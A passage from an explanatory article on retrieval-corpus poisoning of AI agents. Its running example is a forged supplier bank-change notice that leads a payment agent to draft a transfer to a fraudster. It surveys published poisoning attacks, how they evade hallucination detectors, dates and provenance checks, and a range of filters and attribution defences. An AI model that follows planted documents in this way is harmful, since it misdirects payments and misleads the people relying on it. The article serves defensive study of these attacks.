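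A third approach is to measure inside the model how much the answer depends on the retrieved documents. ReDeEP, for example, estimates how much the model draws on them and how much on parametric knowledge, and treats too much reliance on parametric knowledge as a sign of hallucination. This works when a model ignores the contract and invents an account number. But an agent that copies the number from the forged notice is relying on the retrieved text, which ReDeEP treats as healthy.

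### Poisoned answers can look more certain than clean ones

All of these methods look for signs that a model lacks good evidence or is not using it. But a model that repeats a poisoned document has evidence and is using it, and that evidence may be clearer and more direct than anything in the genuine documents. *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, August 2026) measured how this affects a model's confidence.

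In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered questions that require facts from more than one document. In the clean condition, the model received five genuine documents. In the poisoned condition, false passages written with the PoisonedRAG method replaced two of the five. The researchers sampled ten answers per question. The poisoned answers had a higher average token probability than the clean ones, with less variation, and the ten answers to a poisoned question resembled one another more closely.

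A detector that flags low confidence or disagreement would therefore tend to flag clean answers before poisoned ones. According to Ren and colleagues, this happens because attackers write the false passages to make one particular answer as likely as possible. The type of question may also contribute, since the model has to combine several facts from genuine documents, while a planted passage states the answer directly.

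Reversing the rule to flag unusually confident answers would not separate poisoned answers from hallucinations either, because it would also flag confident hallucinations of the type Simhi and colleagues describe. It would flag some correct answers too, since the model should be confident when it has good evidence. If Harrow has never changed banks, and the contract and both letters give the same bank account, the agent will be about as confident in the correct draft as in any other it produces.

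The finding comes from one small model, one set of questions and one method of writing the poison. The Harrow notice contradicts three older documents, and a model that gives weight to both sides could produce a less certain answer than the ones in this test. The test also compared poisoned answers with clean ones, with no separate group of hallucinations. It shows that low confidence is a poor sign of poisoning but does not measure how a poisoned answer differs from a hallucinated one.

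Ren and colleagues also tested existing hallucination detectors on poisoned answers. ReDeEP and HaloScope, which both use the model's internal values, had to separate poisoned answers from clean ones on three sets of questions. ReDeEP had AUROCs of 0.84, 0.79 and 0.77, and HaloScope had 0.66, 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers' own poisoning detector, D-SCAN, did better than both. So the internal values that ReDeEP uses do change when a model reads poisoned text. But if ReDeEP responds to both hallucination and poisoning, the company can't tell from its alarm whether to check the model or the documents.

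Another common way to test an answer is to ask the question again in different words. Kim and colleagues use this test to separate hallucinations that some rephrasing corrects from those that no rephrasing corrects. Rephrasing probably wouldn't expose a forged notice about Harrow's account, because any sensible wording of the question would still retrieve it. Other attacks depend more on the wording. In *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), rephrasing the question reduced the success of the paper's own attack by only 7%, but reduced that of four earlier attacks by 40 to 50%. So an answer that changes with the wording may be an unstable hallucination, or it may come from a poisoned document that the second search failed to return.

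### Poison that causes unsupported answers

The attacks so far try to plant a particular false answer. An attacker may instead accept any answer except the right one, for example to make a competitor's assistant useless. Hu and colleagues also tested this kind of attack. They planted one short text per question in a system that passes three passages to the model. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it left out the correct answer and the hallucination detector LettuceDetect flagged it.

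The share of answers that met this definition rose from 6% without poison to 98% with it for Qwen3-8B, and from 2% to 95% for Llama-3-8B. In one example, a user asks how to fold a quilt and gets an irrelevant reply instead of the usual steps.

These answers may not all belong in the table's bottom row. LettuceDetect judges an answer against a reference text, so its result depends on which text it receives. If it compares the answer with the clean documents, it will also flag an answer that faithfully repeats a planted falsehood. The figures show that a single planted text can spoil almost every answer, but they don't measure how many of the spoiled answers would fail a groundedness check against the documents the system actually retrieved, including the planted one.

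Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, separate the outcomes more finely. They ran five poisoning attacks against six models and sorted the responses into three classes. In the first, the model abstains. In the second, it gives an answer that matches none of the planted falsehoods in the retrieved text. In the third, its answer can be traced to one of them. These are the results for PoisonedRAG when the attacker has no access to the retriever, on two corpora:

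| Model | Natural Questions: abstains / untraceable / traceable | MS MARCO: abstains / untraceable / traceable |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0% / 5% / 95% | 1% / 33% / 66% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% / 8% / 92% | 1% / 42% / 57% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% / 8% / 92% | 2% / 33% / 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14% / 6% / 80% | 9% / 34% / 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 4% / 48% | 28% / 40% / 32% |
| GPT-5-mini | 93% / 0% / 6% | 88% / 2% / 10% |

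A groundedness check would pass most of the traceable answers, because the planted text supports them. On Natural Questions, nearly all the responses from the four open-weight models were traceable. On MS MARCO, a third or more of the responses from five of the six models were untraceable, and an investigator who saw only those responses might well attribute them to hallucination. Giving the models more documents reduced abstentions, but on MS MARCO it often added untraceable answers.

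Some of the untraceable answers may be correct, because none of the three classes is for correct answers. The researchers report these classes only for poisoned runs, so it is unclear how many of the abstentions and untraceable answers would have occurred without the poisoning. GPT-5-mini abstained often, which kept it from repeating many falsehoods, but an attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering would count those abstentions as successes.

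So when a groundedness check flags an answer, the retrieved documents may still be poisoned. If a planted text made the Harrow agent garble supplier payments, the model would look unreliable. The company might spend weeks adjusting the agent's instructions, or replace the model, and leave the planted text in the corpus.

### Running the question again without the document

A more direct way to find out where an answer came from is to change the documents and run the question again. For the Harrow payment, this takes two extra runs, one where the agent receives the contract and the two old letters but not the notice, and one where it receives only the notice. Both runs have to stop before any money moves.

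The original run, with all four documents, produced the new account. The two extra runs can then come out in four ways:

| Without the notice | With the notice alone | What the pattern shows |
|---|---|---|
| Old account | New account | The notice changed the answer and is enough to produce it. |
| Old account | No account, or a different one | The notice changed the answer, but only in combination with another document. |
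| New account | New account | The notice is enough, but so is something else, such as a second forgery or a saved memory. |
| New account | No account, or a different one | The notice is probably not the source. The number came from another document or from the model itself. |

Models answer with some randomness, so a single run of each type can mislead. If the agent swaps two digits in one run out of five, the error may disappear by chance when someone removes the notice, even if the notice did not cause it. The company should repeat each run several times, including the original one with all four documents.

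Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, applied this test to PoisonedRAG, using Llama-3-8B and five retrieved passages per question. They removed the planted passages without replacing them and kept the others in the same order, so that nothing else about the input would change. They looked first at newly induced answers, where the attacker's answer appeared with the poison but not in a clean run. With five planted passages per question on Natural Questions, 90 of 100 questions had newly induced answers, and removing the poison made the attacker's answer disappear in 87 of those 90. With one planted passage, it disappeared in 60 of 62. The results on HotpotQA were similar.

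The researchers then tested each planted passage alone. With five planted passages per question on Natural Questions, the attacker's answer appeared in 92 responses, and in 91 of these cases at least one planted passage could produce it without any other document. They checked for the attacker's answer with a simple text match, so a response that mentioned it only to reject it would also count.

Dahal and Xiong also built an attack for the second pattern in the table, where the planted passage works only together with a genuine one. Of 311 attempts with Llama-3-8B, 27 produced the attacker's answer, and only seven of those needed both passages. In the Harrow case, the planted passage might be a note that gives no account number and only says which of two genuine accounts is now in use. The note alone would not produce a payment, and inspecting the genuine document would reveal nothing wrong.

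### Influence without malice

In the first pattern, the notice changes the answer and is enough to produce it. A genuine change-of-bank notice would produce this pattern just as a poisoned one would, so the test cannot show who wrote the notice or whose bank account it gives.

Automated measures of influence have the same limit. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a detector that estimates which words in each document most influence the model's output. It raises an alarm when the same influential words recur across several documents, since an attack like PoisonedRAG plants several texts that all promote the same answer. In a balanced setting, TRACE caught about 88% of poisoned retrievals and wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones.

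The researchers then collected clean retrievals in which at least three passages directly supported the correct answer. On these, the false-positive rate rose to 39%. This figure is rough because there were only 17 such questions, tested on three models. The increase makes sense because unpoisoned documents that agree also drive the model towards one answer. Chen and colleagues say that TRACE does not determine whether the agreement is benign or malicious.

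### The cost of the test, and several documents with the same lie

If the company already suspects the notice, the test takes two extra runs, plus repeats. If it has no suspect among k documents, it can run the agent without each document in turn and then with each document alone, which takes 2k runs. That is eight runs for the Harrow agent's four documents and 20 for a search that returns ten. Running each of those 20 tests five times takes 100 runs. Testing every pair of the ten documents as well would add 45 combinations.

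Cui and Liu's tracing method reduces the number of model calls. It first finds the highest-ranked passage that contains the bad answer, masks the relevant words, and runs the model again. This one extra call is often enough. If it isn't, the method tests up to five passages, then up to five sentences in the most influential passage, then up to 12 shorter stretches of text. It runs only after something has flagged an answer as suspicious.

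Whether the cost matters depends on the stakes. A company would not want to multiply model calls for every question employees ask a chatbot, but eight or even 40 extra model calls cost little compared with a $48,000 payment to a new account. The test also takes much less time than a phone call to Harrow, though the phone call can establish something the test cannot.

The test is also weaker when several documents contain the same lie. Suppose the fraudster plants the notice and two forged letters that confirm it. If the company removes any one of the three, the other two still give the new account and the agent's answer does not change. Removing documents one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters. Dahal and Xiong avoided this problem because they knew which passages they had planted and could remove all of them together.

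Running each document alone helps here, because the notice and both letters would each produce the new account. Another option is to repeat the removal, as Cui and Liu's method does. If the bad answer remains after the first mask, the method keeps that mask and searches again, by default for up to three rounds.

The company could also remove every document that gives the new account. The agent would then almost certainly return to the old one. Removing every document that gives the old account would have the opposite effect. The test would show that the documents form two groups and that each group can determine the answer, but not which account is false.

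### No detector for all three outcomes

A detector for this purpose would sort answers into correct, hallucinated and poisoned. No published study appears to have trained or tested one on all three. *RevPRAG* (2024) uses the model's internal values to look for poisoned answers. Ansari and Agrahari compared supported answers with unsupported ones, and Ren and colleagues compared clean answers with poisoned ones. A detector could do well in both comparisons and still be unable to tell a poisoned answer from a hallucinated one.

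The closest attempt is a small experiment by Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) in *Who Taught the Lie?*. Their main tool, RAGOrigin, traces a wrong answer to the poisoned texts responsible for it, which makes sense only if poison caused the error. To rule out other causes, they suggest asking the model the same question without any retrieved documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, they attribute the error to the model. They collected 100 ordinary errors per dataset from systems with no poison, and recognised 97% as not caused by poisoning.

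That figure covers only ordinary errors. The method would wrongly clear a poisoned document if the attacker chose a falsehood that the model already tends to produce. In Dahal and Xiong's tests on HotpotQA, the attacker's answer appeared in 17 of 100 responses even when all the documents were clean, though some of those responses may have mentioned it without giving it as the answer.

The method also works less well for private facts. Without documents, the model has no account number for Harrow, so it cannot repeat the wrong one. The check would attribute the error to the documents even if the model had swapped two digits of the genuine number. A groundedness check would catch the swapped digits, so the company would do better to run that first. If the draft passes, the removal test can show which document it depends on, but both tests would give the same results for an honest notice with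 a clerk's typing error as for the fraudster's notice.

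## Can manipulation be told from an honest but wrong source?

Suppose Harrow Paper changed banks in 2023 and sent its customers a notice with the new account number. Last spring it changed banks again and closed that account, but the 2023 notice is still in the corpus. Now suppose instead that Harrow never changed banks, and that a fraudster wrote a notice with the same wording, date and account number, which in this case belongs to the fraudster. An agent that relies on either the outdated notice or the forged one will send the payment to the wrong account.

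### Two notices with the same text

A detector that reads only the text receives the same input in both cases, so it gives both notices the same score and flags both or neither. A larger model or better training data can't change this. Reading the question, the other retrieved documents or the model's internal values doesn't help either if those are also the same in both cases. A detector with some randomness flags both notices with the same probability. If the false-positive rate is the share of honest but wrong notices it flags, its miss rate and false-positive rate on such pairs add up to 100%, which is no better than flagging at random.

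Most forgeries are not word-for-word copies of honest letters, so the argument needs a more general form. Let p(x) be the probability that a forger writes the text x, and h(x) the probability that an honest but mistaken sender writes it. For any detector that reads only x:

miss rate + false-positive rate ≥ Σ min(p(x), h(x))

The sum runs over all possible texts and measures how much the two groups overlap. It is 0 if forgers write only texts that honest senders never write, and 1 if both groups write the same texts equally often. The overlap is small for documents that contain hidden instructions to a model, so a detector can do well on them. It is probably large for bank-change letters, which are short and formulaic, because a forger can copy a genuine one and replace the number. Kumar and Sahaym make a similar point about poison framed as a correction, which has the same surface form as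 a legitimate restatement.

However, an attack that imitates an honest mistake can be less persuasive. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, presented the same false answers either in a plain encyclopaedia-style passage, which stood in for an honest error, or in a passage written with the CorruptRAG method to dismiss the correct answer as outdated. Each test added one such passage to a large corpus, and GPT-5-mini answered the questions. The results cover only questions that the system answered correctly without the false passage, and only cases where it retrieved that passage. In a system that searches once, the plain version produced the false answer on 49% of questions and the CorruptRAG version on 82%. In an agent that can search repeatedly, the figures were 15% and 44%.

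So an attacker who writes exactly like a mistaken author may lose much of the attack's effect. The Harrow forger loses less, because genuine bank-change notices also include a statement that the old details no longer apply.

The difference between the two Harrow notices lies outside their text. A provenance record might show that one arrived from Harrow's own address in 2023 and the other from an unknown address last week. The company's payment history might show two years of accepted payments to the account, or none.

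A provenance filter cannot distinguish a genuine document that nobody has registered from a forgery, so provenance records must be complete to be useful. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested such a filter on UK building rules. The filter withheld text from any file not on a list of approved files. In one run, 2,876 chunks reached the model and none came from the 360 planted documents. But the filter did not check content, so it also withheld a genuine 2026 amendment that the researcher had left off the list.

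The system still answered 17 of 20 questions about the amendment correctly. The software also builds a graph of summaries from its documents. The filter did not check this graph, so the amendment's content reached the model through it, as did some planted claims.

### How much damage stale evidence does

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measures how often an outdated document makes a model abandon a correct answer. The documents give recommendations that used to be right, and nobody forged them to mislead the model, so the study tests stale evidence rather than poisoning, despite its title.

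The researchers collected 317 reversals, which are cases where official guidance or rules changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For each one they wrote a question, a current answer and a superseded answer, with a short document to support each answer. They first asked the model the question without any document. They counted its response to the outdated document only if this first answer was correct, which excludes errors the model would have made anyway.

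With a neutral prompt, the outdated document overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. These figures come from 53 medical questions for Llama-3.1-8B and 51 for Qwen2.5-7B. The rates varied widely by subject. With the same instruction to follow the document, it overturned 91% of Llama-3.1-70B's correct answers in medicine but only 17% in software.

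GPT-5.5, a more recent model, did no better in medicine, where the outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 correct answers the model had given on its own. It did much better elsewhere, with 12 of 46 answers overturned in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The paper does not specify whether GPT-5.5 received the neutral prompt or the instruction to follow the document, so it is unclear which of the smaller models' rates are comparable.

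The models followed current documents just as readily. Six open models received the up-to-date medical documents with the instruction to follow them, and each answered at least 86 of 87 questions correctly. When a model had answered wrongly without a document, the current document corrected it in 97 to 100% of trials. This behaviour makes retrieval useful. A model that ignored every document contradicting its own answer would resist outdated information, but it would also keep giving the answers it learned in training after the rules had changed.

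The test is harder than the Harrow case in one respect. Each model received a single short document with nothing to contradict it, while the Harrow agent also has the contract and two old letters.

### Why dates help so little

The documents in these tests included a year, which the models could have used. To test whether models use dates, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old rule stopped applying. They gave the model the same old document twice, changing only the question's stated date. The old rule was still in force on the first date but not on the second. A model that uses the dates well should give the old answer for the first date and the new answer for the second.

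The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each model gave the old answer after the rule expired. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

A publication date shows how old a document is, but not whether anything has replaced it. Many ten-year-old guidelines are still in force. A model given only publication dates therefore cannot tell whether a document is still current, unless it remembers the change from training. With an explicit expiry date, the model only has to compare two dates, which the large models did almost perfectly. The researchers' analysis of the large models' internal workings supports this explanation, since the components that carried the effect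 also contributed to ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers.

The smaller models still used documents they had labelled as superseded or uncertain. When Ahmed and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to label documents as current, superseded or uncertain, it called all 87 outdated medical documents superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it still answered 35 of 53 questions wrongly. Qwen2.5-7B labelled most of the outdated documents uncertain, then answered 36 of 49 such questions wrongly.

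Another option is to favour newer documents before the model sees them. Similarity alone is little help here. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days", where both versions match the question almost equally well. Ahmed and colleagues therefore ranked documents by a combined score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the document contains explicit language about replacing an earlier rule

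Ranking documents by date as well as similarity reduced the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in medicine and law when the dates were correct. Without dates, the rule made little difference. With wrong dates, it never selected the current document in any of the four subjects, which was worse than ranking by similarity alone. When two versions match the question about equally well, the date decides which ranks higher, so a false date is enough to put the stale version first.

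Sorting documents by publication date can give the wrong order even when the dates are correct. As *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) points out, a document can replace one published after it, because a document's publication and its taking effect are separate events. For example, a law passed in January to take effect in July may replace guidance issued in March.

These remedies work against honest errors because nobody is trying to exploit them. The forger of the Harrow notice can give it a recent date and state that it replaces earlier bank details, which would raise its score under the formula above. The expiry statements that large models followed so well in the experiment were true, but a forger can write false ones. When He tested three fabricated notices of amendments to building rules, the system repeated them in all 18 answers, sometimes giving the correct value but calling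 it superseded. A model that handles stale evidence well may therefore be easier to mislead with a forged update, unless the system accepts such statements only from authenticated sources.

### Edits that leave no trace

In practice, the closest case to identical text is a document in which someone has changed one name or number. A fraudster who alters a digit of Harrow's account number and a clerk who mistypes it can produce the same letter.

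Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, tested a detector on edits of this type. Their "evaluation agent" checks the retrieved documents and the model's answer, and computes a trust index:

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F measures how well the documents support the answer, C measures how well they agree with one another, and P measures how likely they are to be poisoned, based on signals such as override phrases, odd formatting and internal contradictions. The index drops further when P is above 0.7. By default, the agent flags anything with an index below 0.5.

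The researchers tested four types of poison on general-knowledge questions, with about 15 samples of each. The agent caught all 15 samples with inserted instructions, 8 of 15 with an added contradiction, 3 of 15 with misleading qualifiers and none of the 15 with a swapped name or number. With so few samples, the true detection rate for these swaps could be as high as 20%, and the agent may have caught one in a repeat of the test.

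Giri and colleagues call this an architectural limit, not a tuning failure. They tried 125 combinations of weights on a mix of all four attacks, and none beat the defaults. Retrieving more documents did not help either. Tuning helped somewhat in another test, where a stricter threshold raised the share of poisoned samples caught from 41% to 58%, with more false alarms. But the average trust index was only 0.05 lower for samples with swaps than for clean ones, so it is hard for any threshold to separate them.

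Their explanation is that a swapped fact leaves no trace in the wording, so the detector needs knowledge of the world to notice it. They suggest adding a source such as Wikidata, a public database of facts, but have not tested this. A second experiment, on 40 rules for writing secure software, partly supports the explanation. The agent caught 7 of 12 swaps, which the researchers attribute to conflicts between the altered rule and other documents in the collection. It also flagged 17 of 68 clean samples and missed every added contradiction and misleading qualifier.

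The missing knowledge can sometimes come from the rest of the corpus. For the Harrow payment, Wikidata would not help because it does not list suppliers' bank accounts. The older letters would reveal a conflict, but a genuine change of bank would conflict with them too.

### Does it matter whether anyone meant to deceive?

One reply is that the agent does not need to know whether a source is manipulated or honestly wrong. Whether the account on the notice is closed, mistyped or a fraudster's, the agent should not pay until someone has confirmed the number. The stale-document results support this, because even a perfect forgery detector would let all of the stale documents through.

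The harm differs somewhat, though. A payment to a closed account usually comes back, while a fraudster will try to move the money before anyone notices. Intent also affects which checks work. Comparing documents is a sensible way to catch a clerk's typo, because a second letter will probably have the right number, but a fraudster can forge both letters. Korn recommends agents that search repeatedly as a practical defence against honest errors, but considers them insufficient on their own against deliberate poisoning. So although the agent can ignore the motive behind any particular notice, the people who design its checks have to assume that some notices are malicious.

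Intent matters more once the agent has held the payment and the company has to decide what to do about the notice. If the notice is outdated, the company should mark it as expired and keep it, since it may need the old account number to settle a dispute about a past invoice. If a clerk made a typing error, Harrow can send a correction. If the notice is forged, the company should remove it from the corpus, keep a copy as evidence, warn Harrow and look for other documents from the same sender. Blocking Harrow's address over a typing error would cut off genuine invoices, and treating a forgery as a typing error would let the forger try again.

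Tools that trace bad answers to their sources don't distinguish manipulation from honest error. RAGOrigin, from Zhang and colleagues, scores each text by how closely it matches the question and how strongly it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. An outdated notice would probably score high on both, so the tool could label it as poisoned. Cui and Liu warn that deleting a whole passage can discard useful information, and that removing too little can leave the attack working.

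Both tools rely on users to report errors honestly. A fraudster could report a correct payment as a mistake, and the company might respond by deleting Harrow's genuine contract.

The company at least has more time for this decision than the agent has for the payment. Once the transfer is on hold, staff can search the mail logs, call Harrow and compare the notice with earlier letters before they delete anything or accuse anyone.

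## What can filters find in the documents before the model reads them?

Staff will search the mail logs only if they already suspect the Harrow payment. Filters try to identify suspicious documents automatically, and remove or flag them before the model answers from them. A filter that reads only the text can't distinguish between two notices with the same wording, but many attackers don't copy honest documents. They add odd words to raise a document's similarity score, or have a language model write five versions of the same lie. Both methods leave traces that a filter can search for.

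### Text that reads oddly

The simplest filter computes the perplexity of each document and removes every document above a threshold. Perplexity measures how poorly, on average, a small language model such as GPT-2 predicts each token from the ones before it, so a jumble of words has higher perplexity than fluent prose.

A perplexity filter relies on poisoned documents containing text that nobody would naturally write, which is true of some attacks. An attacker with a copy of the retriever can run a program that keeps swapping words in a document until its similarity to the question is as high as possible. The result can include strings like "dade approved sweaters none cheerleading champaign stadiumlium skinned", an example from *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's tests, a perplexity filter removed at least 99.6% of the PoisonedRAG documents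 optimised this way. When the attack instead used a language model to choose readable additions, the filter removed between 2 and 87% of the documents, depending on the retriever and the corpus.

A single score for the whole document can also hide a short odd passage, because the fluent text around it brings the average down. RAGuard, a filter from Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, therefore splits each document into two halves. PoisonedRAG documents have a part that matches the question followed by a part that states the falsehood, so one half may read worse than the other. RAGuard computes three values for each document R:

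gap = f(first half) − f(second half)

maximum = the larger of f(first half) and f(second half)

similarity = σ(E(q), E(R))

Here f is the logarithm of perplexity, and the third value is the retriever's own similarity score. The filter's thresholds come from 1,000 texts drawn at random from the corpus. It flags a document if the gap is among the highest or lowest 2.5% of values in that sample, or if the maximum or the similarity is among the highest 2.5%. It also retrieves 15 documents instead of five, so that genuine text makes up more of the set.

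Cheng and colleagues planted five PoisonedRAG texts for each of 100 questions per corpus. Each cell gives the miss rate and then the false-positive rate:

| Filter | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole text | 41% / 70% | 42% / 40% | 59% / 70% |
| RAGuard, halves only | 11% / 4% | 35% / 3% | 30% / 5% |
| RAGuard, similarity only | 31% / 5% | 80% / 14% | 50% / 12% |
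| RAGuard, all tests | 4% / 3% | 8% / 4% | 6% / 10% |

The miss rates show that the tests catch different documents, but the false-positive rates are inconsistent. RAGuard flags a document if it fails any test, so adding tests cannot lower the false-positive rate. Yet on MS MARCO the complete filter has a false-positive rate of 4%, while the similarity test alone has 14%. Some runs probably used different settings.

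The description of the similarity threshold is also puzzling. The 15 retrieved documents are the closest matches among millions, so nearly all of them should be closer to the question than 97.5% of random texts are. The filter as described would therefore flag nearly all of them. When Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt RAGuard for their audit, they set the thresholds using clean retrieved documents instead of random texts, which makes more sense.

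### Words that serve the retriever

GMTP, short for gradient-based masked token probability, examines only the words that contribute most to a document's similarity score. For each token t in the document, it computes:

gₜ = ‖∇ σ(E(q), E(d))‖, with the gradient taken with respect to the embedding of t

GMTP measures how strongly a small change to each token in a document would change the document's similarity to the question. It keeps up to ten tokens with the highest values, hides each one in turn, and uses BERT, a small model trained to fill gaps in text, to estimate the probability of the original token. The document's score is the average of the five lowest probabilities. GMTP removes the document if its score is less than a tenth of the average score for documents known to be relevant.

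If someone hides the word "account" in "please pay future invoices to our new account", BERT can probably guess it, but it has almost no chance of guessing "stadiumlium". With one of the two retrievers in the main tests, relevant genuine documents scored between 14 and 34% on average, while poisoned documents never averaged more than 0.06%. GMTP removed 97 to 100% of the poisoned documents across three attacks, three corpora and both retrievers, with false-positive rates of about 5% or less.

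Even a filter with a low false-positive rate can hurt retrieval if it removes the most useful documents. With one retriever on MS MARCO, a standard measure of ranking quality fell from 0.52 to 0.39 when GMTP ran without any attack. Payment documents could be especially likely to be removed by mistake, since BERT cannot predict the digits of a genuine account number.

San Kim and colleagues warn that GMTP may miss naturally written misinformation, such as biased news articles, and they did not test it on any. They add that an attacker who skips the optimisation cannot be sure that the system will retrieve the document. However, plain false passages often reached the top five results in the PoisonedRAG tests.

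In one of the GMTP paper's own experiments, which comes close to this case, each PoisonedRAG document contained a single optimised token instead of 30. GMTP removed only 50 to 70% of the poisoned documents that the system retrieved. The change also reduced the number of poisoned documents retrieved, from 773 to 282 on Natural Questions. The Harrow notice contains no optimised tokens.

### Documents in an unusual position

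A filter can also work from embeddings alone. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied attacks in which the planted document contains the question it targets. They found that genuine documents lie surprisingly far from the questions that retrieve them. With one common retriever, the angle between the two embeddings averaged about 70 degrees. A document that contains the question lies much closer to it, in a region where genuine documents are rare.

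Ordinary distance doesn't show this well, because genuine documents vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Xian and colleagues use a version of the Mahalanobis distance, which takes that variation into account:

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the embedding of the new document, μ is the average embedding of a set of documents known to be clean, and Σ describes how those clean embeddings vary. The researchers adjust Σ slightly because it can be numerically unstable with hundreds of dimensions. Suppose the clean embeddings vary independently in two directions, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 1 in the second. A new document 5 units from the average in the first direction scores (5/10)² = 0.25, while one 5 units away in the second scores (5/1)² = 25.

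The filter flags a document that scores higher than 95% of the documents in the clean set. It detected the researchers' own poisoned documents almost perfectly in nearly all their tests on medical texts, and removed over 95% of PoisonedRAG texts. A simpler test uses only the length of the embedding vector, and how well it works depends heavily on the retriever. In San Kim and colleagues' experiments, it removed all the PoisonedRAG documents with one retriever and at most 2% with another.

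The method requires clean documents related to the questions the company wants to protect. For supplier payments, a company should have plenty. But the threshold means about one in 20 genuine documents will fail the test. In a corpus as large as Kumar and Sahaym's collection of legal contracts, that would be nearly 1,700 chunks. A forged letter modelled on Harrow's earlier ones would also probably have an embedding close to theirs.

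### Several versions of one lie

The filters described so far can judge one document at a time. Clustering filters compare the retrieved documents with one another and treat close resemblance as suspicious. An attacker who asks a language model for five texts supporting the same false answer will usually get five similar texts. In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) found an average similarity of 0.976 between poisoned passages on MS MARCO and 0.309 between genuine ones. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough, because the texts differ in wording. When Cheng and colleagues removed them, the system still answered only 13 to 21% of the targeted questions correctly.

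*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sorts the documents into two groups using K-means clustering. The algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each document to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. TrustRAG treats a group as suspicious if its documents are close together. Before removing the group, it checks how much wording the documents share using ROUGE-L, and keeps the group if the overlap is low. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common.

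The second check is meant to keep genuine documents from being discarded when the set contains only one planted text, and by design it lets that text through. TrustRAG leaves such cases to a second stage, in which the language model compares the documents with what it learned in training. In tests with one PoisonedRAG text per question, the first stage alone did little. With Mistral Nemo on HotpotQA, the attack success rate was 68% without a defence, 54% with the first stage and 13% with both. On MS MARCO it was 43%, 44% and 12%. The second stage would help less in the Harrow case, because the model has no knowledge of its own about Harrow's account.

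Clustering can remove many legitimate documents. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested TrustRAG on questions about fictional events, which a model can answer only from the retrieved documents. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of those documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%.

RAGDefender, the filter that Kim, Lee and Koo built, first estimates how many passages are poisoned and then chooses which ones to remove. For questions that one passage can answer, it divides the k retrieved passages into two groups and finds the five most distinctive terms in the set. Its estimate is:

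N = n, if no more than half of the passages contain most of these terms

N = k − n, otherwise

where n is the size of the smaller group. The idea is that poisoned passages repeat the same key terms, so if most passages contain them, the larger group is probably the poisoned one. RAGDefender then takes the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, or one pair if N is 1. It scores each passage by adding up the squares of its similarities in those pairs, and removes the N passages with the highest scores. For questions that need facts from several passages, it estimates N by counting the passages that are unusually similar to the rest.

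The filter can therefore work even when most of the passages are poisoned. On Natural Questions, with four poisoned passages for every genuine one, it reduced the attack success rate against Gemini from 89% to 2%. In sets with 20 poisoned passages and five genuine ones, it estimated an average of 21.4 poisoned passages and caught 94% of the poisoned ones. It did worse in some other set-ups. In a retrieval system called BlendedRAG, with six poisoned passages for every genuine one, the average attack success rate fell only from 90% to 62%.

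For single-passage questions, the formula always gives an N of at least 1, so RAGDefender removes something from every set, even a clean one. This did little harm on Natural Questions, where only one of the five genuine passages contained the answer. Gemini's accuracy dropped by 2%, and the other models' accuracy did not change. The researchers acknowledge that poisoned passages need not form tight clusters and that performance may vary when the system retrieves more than ten passages. They leave stronger adaptive attackers to future work.

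### Keeping the largest set that agrees

Contradiction filters treat agreement between documents as a good sign. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the language model answer the question from each retrieved document separately, so the filter runs before the final answer but after the model has read each document. A smaller model then compares each pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. If that probability exceeds 0.5, the filter links the two documents. The filter then finds the largest set of documents with no links between them (a maximum independent set, in graph theory) and passes only that set to the language model for the final answer.

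With k documents, this takes k extra answers and k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, or ten answers and 45 comparisons for ten documents. Finding the largest set means checking 2ᵏ possible sets. A computer can quickly check the roughly one million sets for 20 documents, but the number doubles with each additional document. For larger collections, Shen and colleagues draw smaller samples that favour more reliable documents and combine the results.

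When two sets are equally large, the filter keeps the one with higher-ranked documents. In the researchers' example, two of five documents are corrupted, and the sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} tie, so the filter keeps {1, 2, 3}. This is reasonable for web search, where search companies have spent decades making the top results hard to manipulate. In a company's corpus, rank may only measure how well a document matches the query, so a forged notice about Harrow's bank details could easily rank first.

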